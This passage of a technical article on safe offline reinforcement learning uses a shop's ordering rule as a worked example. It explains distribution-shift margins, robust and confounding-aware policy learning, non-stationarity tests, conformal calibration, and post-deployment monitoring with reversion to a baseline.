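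| Chains of small steps | Distance between successive policies | The critic's error |

Only Deep SPI's version for finite descriptions comes close to a certificate, but it needs too much data to be practical. The other methods give an assurance about the algorithm, which is a good reason to use them to generate candidate policies. ATAC's assurance is the most useful of these when a program made the logged decisions, because its advantage doesn't depend on a finely tuned β. ARMOR suits a baseline that differs from the logged behaviour.

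An estimate of improvement can also be mistaken for a certificate. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses the common practice of imitating only the successful runs in a log, which developers use to fine-tune language models. If the imitation is exact, the new policy is never worse, and the size of the policy change equals the relative improvement, to a first approximation. An organisation can measure this change without new trials. But suppose two actions each have a 50% chance of success, and the log contains 50 trials of each, with 30 successes for the first and 20 for the second. Imitating the successes gives the actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The measure then indicates a 4% improvement, although the true improvement is zero.

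An organisation that trains a network by any of these methods should therefore test the finished policy on held-out data. The test's confidence radius doesn't depend on the size of the network, the number of states or realisability. The shop's 400 weeks give a radius of 1.36 whether the policy is a network with a million parameters or a rule with two, as long as those weeks weren't used for training or for choosing α, β or T.

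When replay is impossible and the test must use importance sampling, a ratio limit keeps more of the data usable. If every per-step ratio lies between 0.9 and 1.1, 400 runs of 100 steps have an effective sample size of at least about 148. The organisation can calculate the effective sample size from the log before it looks at any returns, and train a policy closer to the old one if it is too small.

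## Guarding against an environment that changes after the data were logged

A held-out test covers only the environment that produced its records. The shop's lower bound of 0.64 applies to weeks like the 400 in its log. Suppose the candidate gains 3 on average in busy weeks and loses 2 in quiet ones, and 80% of the recorded weeks were busy, so the average gain is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.0. If a competitor opens nearby and only 30% of future weeks are busy, the average gain becomes −0.5, and the shop should have kept its old rule. Logging ten thousand more weeks under the old conditions would not have prevented this error, because it would only have made the estimate of the old average more precise.

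The shop can't rule out such a change using the log alone, so it has to assume a limit on how far the future may differ from the past. An *ambiguity set* contains every environment that the assumption allows, and the guarantee must hold in all of them. A larger set covers more possible changes, but it also leads the shop to reject more good candidates.

### A margin for whole recorded paths

Huang and colleagues place the ambiguity set around the distribution of whole replay paths, which for the shop are weeks of demand. Let f(ω) be the gain from running the candidate instead of the old rule on path ω, and let F be a class of functions that includes this gain for every pair of policies the shop might compare. The largest change in mean over the class is

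ξ = sup_{f in F} | E_deployment[f] − E_replay[f] |.

Statisticians call a distance of this form an *integral probability metric*. The shop can't calculate it exactly, because it has no records from the future, so ξ is a limit the shop assumes.

With that limit, a replay result carries over to deployment in three steps.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true replay gain is at least the lower confidence bound L.
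2. By the definition of ξ, the deployment gain is at least the replay gain minus ξ.
3. The deployment gain is therefore at least L − ξ, which is not negative if L ≥ ξ.

The shop only has to change its pass mark from zero to ξ. With ξ = 0.5, the candidate's bound of 0.64 passes, and the shop can certify a gain of at least 0.14 a week. With ξ = 1.0, the candidate fails and the shop keeps the old rule. The failure probability δ covers sampling error in the replay data but not a wrong ξ. In the example of the competitor, the gain fell by 2.5, so a certificate based on ξ = 0.5 would have been worthless.

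More data can help only if the average gain exceeds ξ. An average gain of 2.0 would pass at ξ = 1.0 with 738 weeks of records, but it would fail at ξ = 2.5 with any number of weeks. To be confident in advance that a candidate will pass, the shop needs a true replay gain of at least ξ plus twice the confidence radius, which is 3.22 for ξ = 0.5 and 400 weeks.

The margin applies to the gain, not to each rule's cost. If the storeroom's rent rises, both rules cost the same amount more, so the gain doesn't change. A shop that bounded the two costs separately would have to allow for the rent twice.

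The definition assumes that both rules would face the same future demand. If fuller shelves attract more customers, the shop has to make ξ large enough to cover that too.

### The choice of distance

ξ depends on the class F as well as on the future. Suppose F contains every function with values between −10 and 10. Then ξ is 20 times the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A bound of 0.64 therefore protects the shop if up to 3.2% of its weeks are replaced by weeks of any other kind.

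The total variation distance ignores how similar two weeks are. Suppose that every future week has 10 more customers than a recorded one. The new weeks might never match an old one exactly, so the total variation distance can be 1 and ξ can be 20, which is too large for any candidate to pass the test. The *Wasserstein distance* handles this case better because it measures how far, on average, the old outcomes must be moved to turn them into the new ones, using the smallest moves possible. If one extra customer changes a week's gain by at most 0.05, a Wasserstein distance of 10 customers gives ξ = 0.5.

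Total variation can give the smaller margin for rare, extreme events. If 1% of future weeks bring a festival and 1,000 extra customers, the average movement is again 10 customers and the Wasserstein margin is still 0.5, but the total variation margin is 0.2. Both limits are valid in this example, so the shop can use the smaller margin.

### Sets for single steps

An organisation that can't replay whole paths can instead allow the environment's transition probabilities to vary within sets. These sets are similar to those of Petrik and colleagues, but their size depends on how much the environment is expected to change, so they don't shrink as the log grows.

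In the earlier example of a small order, the next morning's stock could be zero, low, medium or high, and the average value of the next state was 5.5. Suppose each transition may change by a total variation distance of 0.1. The worst case moves a probability of 0.1 from high stock to zero stock, which lowers the average to 4.5. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes how to find this worst case by searching over a single number, even when there are many possible next states.

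The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the estimated probabilities p₀ to changed probabilities p is Σ p ln(p/p₀). It penalises large relative changes, so making a rare outcome ten times as likely costs far more than making it twice as likely. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, use the fact that the lowest average value over all p with a divergence of at most η equals

max_{β ≥ 0} { −β ln E₀[ exp(−V/β) ] − βη }.

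V is the value of the next state, and E₀ is the average under the estimated probabilities. The formula replaces a search over every possible p with a search over one number, β. The worst-case p is proportional to p₀ exp(−V/β), so it shifts probability smoothly from high-value next states to low-value ones.

| Next morning's stock | Value | Estimated probability | Worst case, total variation 0.1 | Worst case, KL 0.1 |
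| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Low | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| High | 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Average value | | 5.50 | 4.50 | 4.18 |

(A radius of 0.1 means something different for each distance, so the last two columns don't show that one is more cautious than the other.)

For the KL column, β = 3 gives 3.81, β = 6.5 gives 4.18 and β = 15 gives 3.71. Every β gives a value at or below the true worst case, and the best β gives the worst case exactly. A poor search for β therefore makes the result too cautious but never unsafe, as long as p₀ is right.

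A serious limitation of KL sets is that they exclude any distribution p that allows an outcome to which p₀ gives zero probability, because the divergence is then infinite. If p₀ gives a supplier's bankruptcy zero probability because it never appeared in the log, a KL set cannot account for it at any radius. A total variation set can, if the analyst lists bankruptcy among the possible states.

Wasserstein sets can also include new outcomes, if they are close to old ones. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the worst case by replacing each recorded next state with the worst state within a distance r. This is exact only if r limits how far each outcome moves. The paper presents it as exact for a Wasserstein distance under which r limits only the average move, so some outcomes can move further than r. Suppose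 the next morning's stock is always 2 units, any stock is worth 10, an empty shelf is worth 0, and r is 1. If every outcome moves by at most 1 unit, at least 1 unit stays on the shelf and the value is still 10. Moving half of the outcomes by 2 units gives the same average distance but can lower the value to 5. If the value changes by at most K per unit of distance, subtracting Kr from the average value is safe in either case.

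### How small changes add up

The single-step sets have to cover every step of a long run, and their effects accumulate. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, prove that if no transition changes by more than a total variation distance of ε, one policy's return changes by at most

2γR_max ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.01, a policy's return can change by up to 7.6, while the largest possible return is 20. The gain over a baseline is the difference between two returns, and both can change by this much, so the margin doubles to 15.2. A 1% change per step could then cancel a gain of three-quarters of the largest possible return.

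The term is squared because the horizon determines both how many chances the changed environment has to send the policy off course and how much reward each departure can lose. At γ = 0.95 the horizon is about 20 steps. If each step has a 1% chance of a departure that loses up to 20 in later rewards, the expected loss is up to about 4. The formula gives almost twice that because it also allows for rewards as low as −1.

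For rewards between 0 and 1, the classic version of this result, the *simulation lemma*, gives 3.8. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that even this counts some errors more than once. The usual proof adds another ε at every step, so after 200 steps at 1% it has 200% of the probability in the wrong place. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that the two environments still share. At least 1 − ε of it survives each step, so after 200 steps at least 13% is still shared. When only the transitions change, their limit is

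1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

| Change per step, ε | Hossain and colleagues | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 3.19 |
| 0.05 | 38 | 19 | 9.74 |

All three columns use γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1. The last column can't be improved without further assumptions, because one environment reaches it exactly. In that environment, a policy earns 1 at every step before the change. After the change, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling permanently into a state where it earns nothing, so its return drops from 20 to 16.8.

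*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better guarantees must come from how developers train a simulator, since the analysis of the gap can't be tightened further. Better training can reduce the simulator's errors but can't stop the real environment from changing.

The worst case is too pessimistic when an environment recovers from setbacks. Suppose that in the example above, the policy has a 50% chance of returning from the bad state at each step. The same 1% change then lowers the policy's value by 0.36 instead of 3.19. A shop usually recovers like this, since it can sell surplus stock within days. A patient who suffers a stroke may not recover, so the pessimistic figure may be realistic for such problems.

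Short paths also limit the effect of a changing environment. If each day's demand probabilities change by at most 0.005, the probabilities of whole weeks change by at most 1 − 0.995⁷, or about 3.4%. For gains between −10 and 10, that gives ξ = 0.69, and the shop's candidate would narrowly fail. The shop could lower this figure by showing that a change in one day's demand can't move the gain all the way from −10 to 10.

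### Sampling error and environment shift together

A small log gives only a rough estimate of the old environment, and the new environment may differ from the old one. These two problems can make each other worse. Qiao and colleagues trained a policy for the Hopper robot on one log from the normal robot and another from a robot with restricted joints. When they restricted the test robot's joints, the policy lost 40.9% of its performance at a medium level of change and 72.4% at a hard one. A policy trained with only a tenth of the normal robot's data lost more at every level.

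In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) use the log to build a confidence region of models that could describe the old environment. Around each model, they place a set of environments that it might change into. They score each policy by its lowest return over all the environments in these sets and pick the policy with the highest score. If the confidence region contains the true old environment and the new environment is in the set around it, the policy's return after deployment is at least its score.

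For total variation sets, the allowances for sampling error and for later changes in the environment are added together. In the small-order example, the allowance for sampling error with 40 records is about 0.32, and the environment may shift by another 0.1, for a total of about 0.42.

| Records of the small order | Worst average value, sampling error only | Worst average value, sampling error and shift |
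| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 2.63 | 1.92 |
| 160 | 3.92 | 3.12 |
| Unlimited | 5.50 | 4.50 |

More records remove the first allowance and leave the second.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best possible worst-case return is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded runs, apart from logarithmic factors. The result covers some large state spaces, including certain models based on neural networks. The log must cover the states that the best robust policy would reach in both the old environment and the changed ones. This is demanding because a changed environment may lead the policy to states it rarely reached in the old one. For example, a log recorded while a supplier was reliable may contain few of the low-stock days that an unreliable supplier would cause.

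How much data robust learning needs depends on the distance. Chi and colleagues review results for a learner that can draw samples of any state-action pair from a simulator, which is easier than working from a log. For total variation sets of radius σ, the number of samples needed to come within a of the best worst-case return is about

|S||A| / ( (1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · a² ),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Ordinary learning needs |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ a²), so the robust problem is never harder by this measure. At γ = 0.95 and σ = 0.1, it needs half as many samples. The opponent can send some of the probability to the worst state at every step, which makes the differences between states smaller and easier to estimate.

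For sets based on the χ² divergence, a measure of squared relative changes, robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning. KL sets have the worst known guarantees. *ORVIT* (2025) studies a learner that collects its own data over runs of H steps. Its proven sample requirement for KL sets includes a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for five-step runs. The best known lower bound has no such factor, so the true requirement may be far smaller. Both formulas also divide by the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy. Rare outcomes matter because a KL worst case can multiply their probability, and the learner can account for this only if it knows they exist. An outcome with a probability of 0.1% has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 records.

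### Robust methods in practice

DR-SAC applies the KL worst case to neural networks. It adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that rewards a policy for high returns and varied actions. SAC's target for a value estimate includes the average value of the next state, and DR-SAC replaces that average with the worst-case formula.

Each state-action pair has its own best β, and finding them one at a time is slow, so DR-SAC trains a network to predict β for all pairs. In tests by Cui and colleagues, training this way took less than 2% as long as with the exact search and produced policies that were about as robust or more so. The formula also needs an average over many possible next states, but a log of continuous measurements usually contains only one for each pair, so DR-SAC trains a generative model on the log and draws extra next states from it. If the generative model misses bad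 outcomes, the estimate will be too high, whereas a wrong β only makes the estimate more cautious.

Cui and colleagues trained policies on data from the original versions of five simulated tasks, then changed the simulators. When they lengthened a pendulum by 20%, DR-SAC scored 35% better than SAC. On a spacecraft-landing task, it scored 240 with engine power changed by 20%, while every other method fell below 180. With 30% less power, its score was 9.8 times SAC's. The gain was smaller on HalfCheetah, where DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 as the damping in the back leg varied by up to 50%, while SAC fell below 5,950. DR-SAC took two to three times as long to train as SAC, but an earlier robust method, RFQI, took 5 to 23 times as long as DR-SAC.

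These results show that the method can tolerate some realistic changes, but they don't test the KL guarantee. The pendulum simulator is deterministic, so each state and action leads to exactly one next state. Changing the pendulum's length changes that next state, which makes the KL divergence between the old and new transitions infinite. The tested change was therefore outside every KL set around the original simulator. The ratio of 9.8 is also high partly because SAC's score was close to zero.

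*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 robust methods under 273 kinds and levels of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups did markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The type of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. Methods that learn from a fixed log also gained less from robustness than those that could keep interacting with the environment. An organisation should therefore test a robust policy on the changes it expects, rather than assume that a method labelled robust will handle them.

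A high worst-case return doesn't certify that a policy improves on the baseline, because the baseline may do better in the same environment. Blanchet and colleagues compare their policy with the best robust policy, and Cui and colleagues compare theirs with other learning methods, so neither result shows whether an organisation should replace its current policy.

The transfer rule does compare a policy with the baseline, because ξ limits the change in the gain. An organisation can produce a candidate with DR-SAC or a similar method, then require the candidate's replay bound to exceed ξ. If it can't replay whole paths, it can take ξ from the step-by-step limits, but these require a large gain. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and a 1% change per step, even Lobel and Parr's limit requires a lower bound of 6.39 on the gain, twice the limit of 3.19 on the change in one policy's value.

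### Unrecorded causes of logged actions

A similar method can handle logs that omit some of the reasons for past decisions. Even if the environment has not changed, these omissions make it unclear how to interpret the recorded outcomes.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. Observational data suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. In a parallel clinical trial, heart disease was so common among the treated women that the researchers stopped their treatment early. A policy learned from the observational data could have recommended a harmful treatment with great confidence.

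Kallus and Zhou consider single decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. From the log, an analyst can estimate ẽ, the probability that a patient with a given record received the treatment they did. The true probability, e, may also depend on something that the doctor noticed and did not write down. The method assumes a limit Γ ≥ 1 on how much this could matter:

1/Γ ≤ [ e / (1 − e) ] ÷ [ ẽ / (1 − ẽ) ] ≤ Γ.

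The middle term compares the true odds of the treatment with the estimated odds. Γ = 1 means that the log contains every relevant cause. If ẽ is 0.5 and Γ is 1.5, e can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

Importance weights are inversely proportional to e, so the limit on e gives each patient a range of possible weights, from 1 + (1/ẽ − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ(1/ẽ − 1). The method finds the weights within these ranges that make the new policy look worst compared with the baseline. The loss under those weights is the policy's worst-case *regret*, and the method chooses the policy with the smallest one. Keeping the baseline always gives a regret of zero.

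Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with identical records and treated half of them. Sixty of the 100 treated patients recovered, as did 50 of the 100 untreated ones. The baseline is to treat nobody, so treatment appears to add 10 percentage points to the recovery rate. With Γ = 1.5, each weight can be between 1.67 and 2.5. The worst case gives low weights to the treated patients who recovered and high weights to those who didn't, and does the opposite for untreated patients. After dividing by the total weight in each group, the recovery rates are 50% with treatment and 60% without it. Treatment could therefore lower the recovery rate by 10 points, so the hospital should keep its baseline.

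With Γ = 1.2, the worst-case rates are 55.6% and 54.5%, so treatment still does better. The break-even point is Γ = √1.5, or about 1.22. This number is often more useful than a single yes-or-no answer, because doctors can discuss whether an unrecorded symptom could plausibly have changed the odds of treatment by 22%. Data from more patients would not answer that question, since the range of weights doesn't depend on the size of the log.

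Kallus and Zhou prove that if the true odds stay within the limit, their policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the log grows. They also built a partly simulated case from the hormone therapy studies, where they learned policies from the observational data and tested them on the randomised trial. Ordinary methods produced harmful policies, while the robust method could improve on the baseline for a range of possible treatment effects.

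*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives an explicit formula for the largest possible regret under this kind of limit. In its simulations, the new estimator was the only method that remained robust as hidden causes became stronger. But the experiment raised the assumed Γ along with the true strength of those causes, which a hospital could not do because it doesn't know that strength.

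Γ also applies only to the period when the data were logged. If its patients have changed since then, the hospital also has to subtract a margin for that change from the worst-case gain.

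## Setting the size of the shift margin

The shop's candidate passes if its lower bound of 0.64 is at least ξ, the assumed limit on how much the gain can change between replay and deployment. The log alone can't determine ξ, so the shop has to base it on past shifts, signs of the coming one, or an explicit assumption.

### Measuring past shifts

Huang and colleagues suggest using past decision dates for which later data are now available. At each date, the shop replays two rules on the weeks before it and again on the weeks after it. The discrepancy is the absolute difference between the average gain before the date and the average gain after it. For their grocery data, they use 365 days before each date and 30 days after.

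Their simplest estimator pools the discrepancies for every pair of rules compared in recent periods and takes an upper quantile, such as the value that 90% of them don't exceed. This needs no model, but it can miss a serious shift. Suppose the shop compares 50 pairs of rules at each of ten dates, and a large shift affects all 50 pairs at one date. Those 50 discrepancies are a tenth of the 500, so the 90% quantile can be smaller than all of them. Keeping only the largest discrepancy from each date avoids this.

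The choice of rules matters too. If the two rules in each earlier pair differed by only a few units of stock, a fall in demand would hardly have changed the gain of one over the other, but it could be expensive for a candidate that stocks up to 100. The shop can avoid this problem by replaying the candidate itself around the past dates.

### Ten past discrepancies

Suppose the shop does this for ten dates, half a year apart, and finds that the gain changed by

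0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 2.40.

The largest change came when roadworks closed the street. Nine of the ten values are no larger than 0.55, so the shop could use 0.55 as the 90% quantile, and the candidate would pass by 0.09. Many statistics programs interpolate between the ninth and tenth values and return 0.735, in which case the candidate would fail. The shop should therefore choose the quantile formula before it sees whether the candidate passes.

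Neither number is a true bound, since the gain has already changed by 2.40 once. The 5% failure probability δ covers only errors in the replay, so the shop has to add the chance that the shift exceeds the quantile. Even if the shop knew the exact 90% quantile of future shifts, its total failure probability could be as high as 5% + 10% = 15%.

With only ten values, the shop doesn't know that quantile. *Conformal prediction* allows for this by using ranks. If the next discrepancy is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven, it has a 2/11 chance, or about 18%, of exceeding the ninth smallest past value. The total failure probability could then reach 23%. To cover the next discrepancy with 90% probability, the shop must use the value whose rank is 0.9 × 11, rounded up to 10. That value is 2.40, so the candidate fails. For 95%, the rank would be 11, so ten values can't provide a finite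 margin.

To keep the total at 5%, the shop could allow 2.5% for each kind of error. It would then need at least 39 past discrepancies, or almost 20 years of half-yearly periods, and its confidence radius would grow from 1.36 to 1.48.

The ranking argument fails for a shift with no precedent, such as the arrival of the town's first competitor. The shop has to consider such cases separately, for example by removing a third of the customers from its records and replaying both rules on the rest. The result is no more reliable than the guess about how many customers would leave.

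The example also assumes that the shop knew its true gain in every period, but real discrepancies include sampling noise. The shop's weekly gains have a standard deviation of 4, so an average over 26 weeks has a standard error of 0.78. Even if nothing changed between periods, one discrepancy in ten would exceed about 1.3, twice the largest margin at which the candidate would still pass. With 30-day windows, the figure would be about 3.2. Longer windows reduce this noise, but they leave the shop with fewer discrepancies.

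### Using signs of the coming shift

A quantile of past discrepancies does not use what the shop already knows about the coming months. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a second estimator, a model that predicts an upper quantile of the discrepancy from features of the shift. For the grocery data, these features are the changes in average demand, its standard deviation, the share of days with no demand, discounts, displays, mailed advertisements and holidays. The analyst fits the model only to earlier periods and can add an allowance for a small sample.

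Suppose the shop's model sets the margin at 0.20, plus 0.05 for every change of one customer per day in average demand. A new housing estate should bring ten more customers a day, so the model's margin is 0.70. Huang and colleagues recommend using the larger of this figure and the historical quantile. The quantile was 0.55, so the margin is 0.70 and the candidate policy fails.

The shop fits the model to changes it measured afterwards, but when it decides, it has only forecasts. If the estate brings 20 customers instead of the forecast ten, the margin should have been 1.20. A model with seven features could also fit ten past periods almost perfectly and still predict badly.

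A third estimator measures the distance between the replayed weeks and a stand-in for future ones, such as the latest month or records from a town where a competitor has already opened. The analyst describes each week by a few numbers and compares their distributions. This comes closest to the definition of ξ, but it can miss changes that those numbers don't reflect. If the shop describes each week only by its total number of customers, the distance stays at zero when 100 customers switch from weekdays to Saturday, even though the shop might then run out every Saturday under the new rule. Taking the largest of several estimates doesn't help if they all miss the same change.

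*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses warning signs to forecast the environment itself. Its method predicts a parameter from recent noisy observations, then finds a good policy for the predicted environment. The method assumes that this parameter fully describes how the environment is changing. The shop could use its supplier's delivery time as the parameter, but only if demand and prices stayed the same.

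### Forecasting from the trend

If the gain has been falling steadily, the shop can extend the trend instead of treating each past change as unpredictable. Suppose the candidate's weekly gain over the old rule fell in a straight line from 3.0 to 1.0 over the 400 weeks. The average is 2.0, but the line predicts a gain of only 0.74 one year after the log ends. If the weekly gains vary around the line with a standard deviation of 4, the forecast has a standard error of 0.48, compared with 0.2 for the average. The forecast's approximate 95% lower bound is −0.05, so the candidate fails, although a t-test on the average gave a lower bound of 1.67.

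Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) develop a test of this kind in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*. They first consider an explicit limit on how much the environment can change between episodes (complete runs of the task). Like the earlier limits on single steps, this usually gives a margin too large to be useful, and the margin grows with every episode.

They instead assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time. Their method, SPIN, works as follows.

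1. Use importance sampling to estimate how well the policy would have done in each past episode.
2. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to the future episode.
3. Keep the fitted curve, toss a coin for each past episode to decide whether to reverse the sign of its error, and fit the curve again. Many repetitions show how uncertain the forecast is.
4. Deploy the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast exceeds the upper bound on the baseline's forecast. Each bound gets half of the failure probability.

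The aim is a 95% probability that the new policy does no worse than the baseline in that future episode. The theorem guarantees the intervals' stated accuracy only as the number of past episodes grows without limit. It also assumes that the type of curve is suitable, that the errors are independent, and that the policy's own actions do not cause the change.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests changed with the seasons. The table gives averages over 1,000 settings for each method. The baseline was nearly optimal at the start, and the target failure rate was 5%.

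| Speed of change | Failure rate, SPIN | Failure rate, test assuming no change | Failure rate, forecast without a test | Improvement, SPIN | Improvement, test assuming no change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The test that assumed no change was most dangerous when change was slow. Faster change made its estimates noisier, so it kept the baseline more often. An organisation therefore can't dismiss a shift just because it is gradual.

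SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded its target at the two highest speeds. Its intervals are approximate, and it reuses test data to save samples. In a diabetes simulator, where performance did not follow the assumed curves exactly, its failure rate stayed near 5%. But it does not protect against sudden breaks, so it would not have predicted the roadworks.

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) uses similar forecasts to search for a policy. On three simulated tasks, its method generally coped better with change than one that learned only from the newest data and one that weighted all past data equally. The method has no safety guarantee, so any policy it finds would still have to pass a safety test.

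### Calibrating how far the policy may move

Some of the shift comes from the new policy itself, and an organisation can limit that part by calibrating the size of the policy change on data from a policy it trusts. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a cap β on the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the trusted policy's. For each action a in situation x, the method takes the smaller of π(a|x) and β · π₀(a|x), where π is the new policy and π₀ is the trusted one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

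In the ordering example, the program placed small, medium and large orders with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose a new policy uses 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With β = 0.2, the capped policy matches the old program. With β = 1, its probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and with β = 4 it matches the new policy.

To choose β, the method needs a loss between 0 and B for each action, such as 1 for breaking a constraint and 0 otherwise. It starts near the trusted policy and raises β in steps. At each step, it reweights the past records to estimate the capped policy's average loss, assigning the largest possible loss to the next, unseen case. It stops when the estimate exceeds the user's limit α and keeps the last β that passed. It stops there because trying every β and keeping the largest that passed would favour estimates that were low by chance.

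The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration record is replaced by another. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The trusted policy's own expected loss must be at most α, and the analyst must know every policy's action probabilities. The theorem also uses exact weights, which take too long to compute in practice, so the algorithm approximates them.

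Prinster and colleagues tested the method on three data sets, using a learner that chose which examples to study next. With α = 0.2, the method kept the rate of constraint violations at the target while the learner's prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without the cap. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated molecule-design problem. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints. Loose limits, which allowed more than 60% of proposals to fail, slightly improved the final results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

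This method can't replace ξ. It assumes that the distribution of situations the policy faces stays the same, and Prinster and colleagues say recalibration may be necessary if that distribution changes. It also limits an average loss, which doesn't by itself show that the new policy's return is at least the baseline's.

Calibration can fail badly when the data come from a policy unlike the one that will run. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) studies controllers that rely on an imperfect model of a physical system. The controller keeps a margin r for the model's error. Changing r changes how the controller acts, which changes the errors it encounters. In one example, a controller is always safe while it collects the calibration data, but a new controller that uses the resulting margin always becomes unsafe.

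Their solution is to change the controller gradually. In each round, they run the current controller, find the largest model error in each run, and take an upper quantile q of these errors. They then choose the next margin r′ so that

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the error can grow when the margin changes. If r = 1.0, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.3, the next margin is about 0.85. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the next controller's error stays within its margin in at least a fraction 1 − α of runs. This requires a valid κ. The general formula for it grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it can be too cautious for long tasks.

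A test in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles used 200 calibration runs per round and a target of 90%. Recalibrating each round with the term for the change in policy kept the error within the margin in 99.8% of runs. Recalibrating without that term gave 87.2%, and calibrating only once gave 66.8%. Both simpler methods missed the target, but none of the three caused a collision, so the experiment does not show that the simpler margins were dangerous in this maze. On a pendulum task, calibrating once worked well.

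The shop has a similar problem if fuller shelves attract more customers, because ξ then depends on the candidate. It could raise its stock limit from 60 to 70 and measure how customers react before raising it further.

### Reporting the margin

Because ξ can be chosen in so many ways, a manager learns little from a single pass or fail. The report should show the result for several margins, with the source of each.

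| Basis for the margin | ξ | Certified gain | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0 | 0.64 | Pass |
| Ninth of ten past discrepancies | 0.55 | 0.09 | Pass |
| Break-even | 0.64 | 0 | Pass |
| Model with the new housing estate | 0.70 | None | Fail |
| Largest past discrepancy | 2.40 | None | Fail |

The *break-even margin* is the largest ξ at which the candidate still passes. It equals the lower bound, so the shop can calculate it without knowing anything about the future. The manager can then consider whether a change of 0.64 is plausible, which is easier if the report puts it in familiar terms. If the candidate gains 3 in busy weeks and loses 2 in quiet ones, each percentage-point drop in the share of busy weeks lowers the average gain by 0.05, so a margin of 0.64 covers a fall in that share from 80% to about 67%.

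The report should also state how many past periods the shop used, the quantile and its formula, any extra allowance, and the model's features. If ξ is a quantile, the shop should add the chance of exceeding it to δ and report the total. If ξ is the ninth of the ten discrepancies, that total is 23%, so claiming "95% confidence" would be wrong.

A margin can also be so large that no candidate passes, however much data the shop collects. The shop could then certify the new rule for a shorter period, if that gives conditions less time to change, or try it in a small part of the business. It should not lower ξ just to let the candidate pass. If every candidate fails only because of the margin, the report should include that reason, because the manager might otherwise conclude that the old rule can't be improved.

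### Monitoring and reverting to the baseline

After the shop deploys the new rule, it can keep checking the margin by replaying the old rule on each new week's data. Waiting for strong proof of harm would take too long. If the true gain had fallen to −0.5, a t-test would need more than three years of data to have even a 50% chance of showing that the gain was below zero.

The shop can use a stricter rule because it loses little by going back to the baseline. It could, for example, go back if the average gain over the first 26 weeks is negative. If the true gain is still 2.0, the chance of going back unnecessarily is about 0.5%. If the true gain has fallen to −0.5, the chance of going back is about 74%. The shop should set the threshold and the dates of its checks before deployment, so that nobody can explain away a bad result.

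Monitoring demand can give an earlier warning than monitoring the gain. Suppose 80% of past weeks were busy, and the shop decides to revert if at most four of the first ten weeks are busy. If demand hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.6%. If only 30% of weeks are now busy, the shop has an 85% chance of noticing within ten weeks. This check detects only changes that the shop thought to measure, so the shop should also monitor the gain. To detect such shifts, Prinster and colleagues recommend *conformal martingales*, which are running scores that tend to grow when new data stop resembling the old. An organisation can check them at any time without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

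Reverting to the old policy helps only if it still works. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) similarly requires that its controllers bring the error rate below the target if they act cautiously for long enough. The shop's old rule may also do badly if the supplier becomes unreliable, and reverting won't win back customers who left after finding empty shelves.

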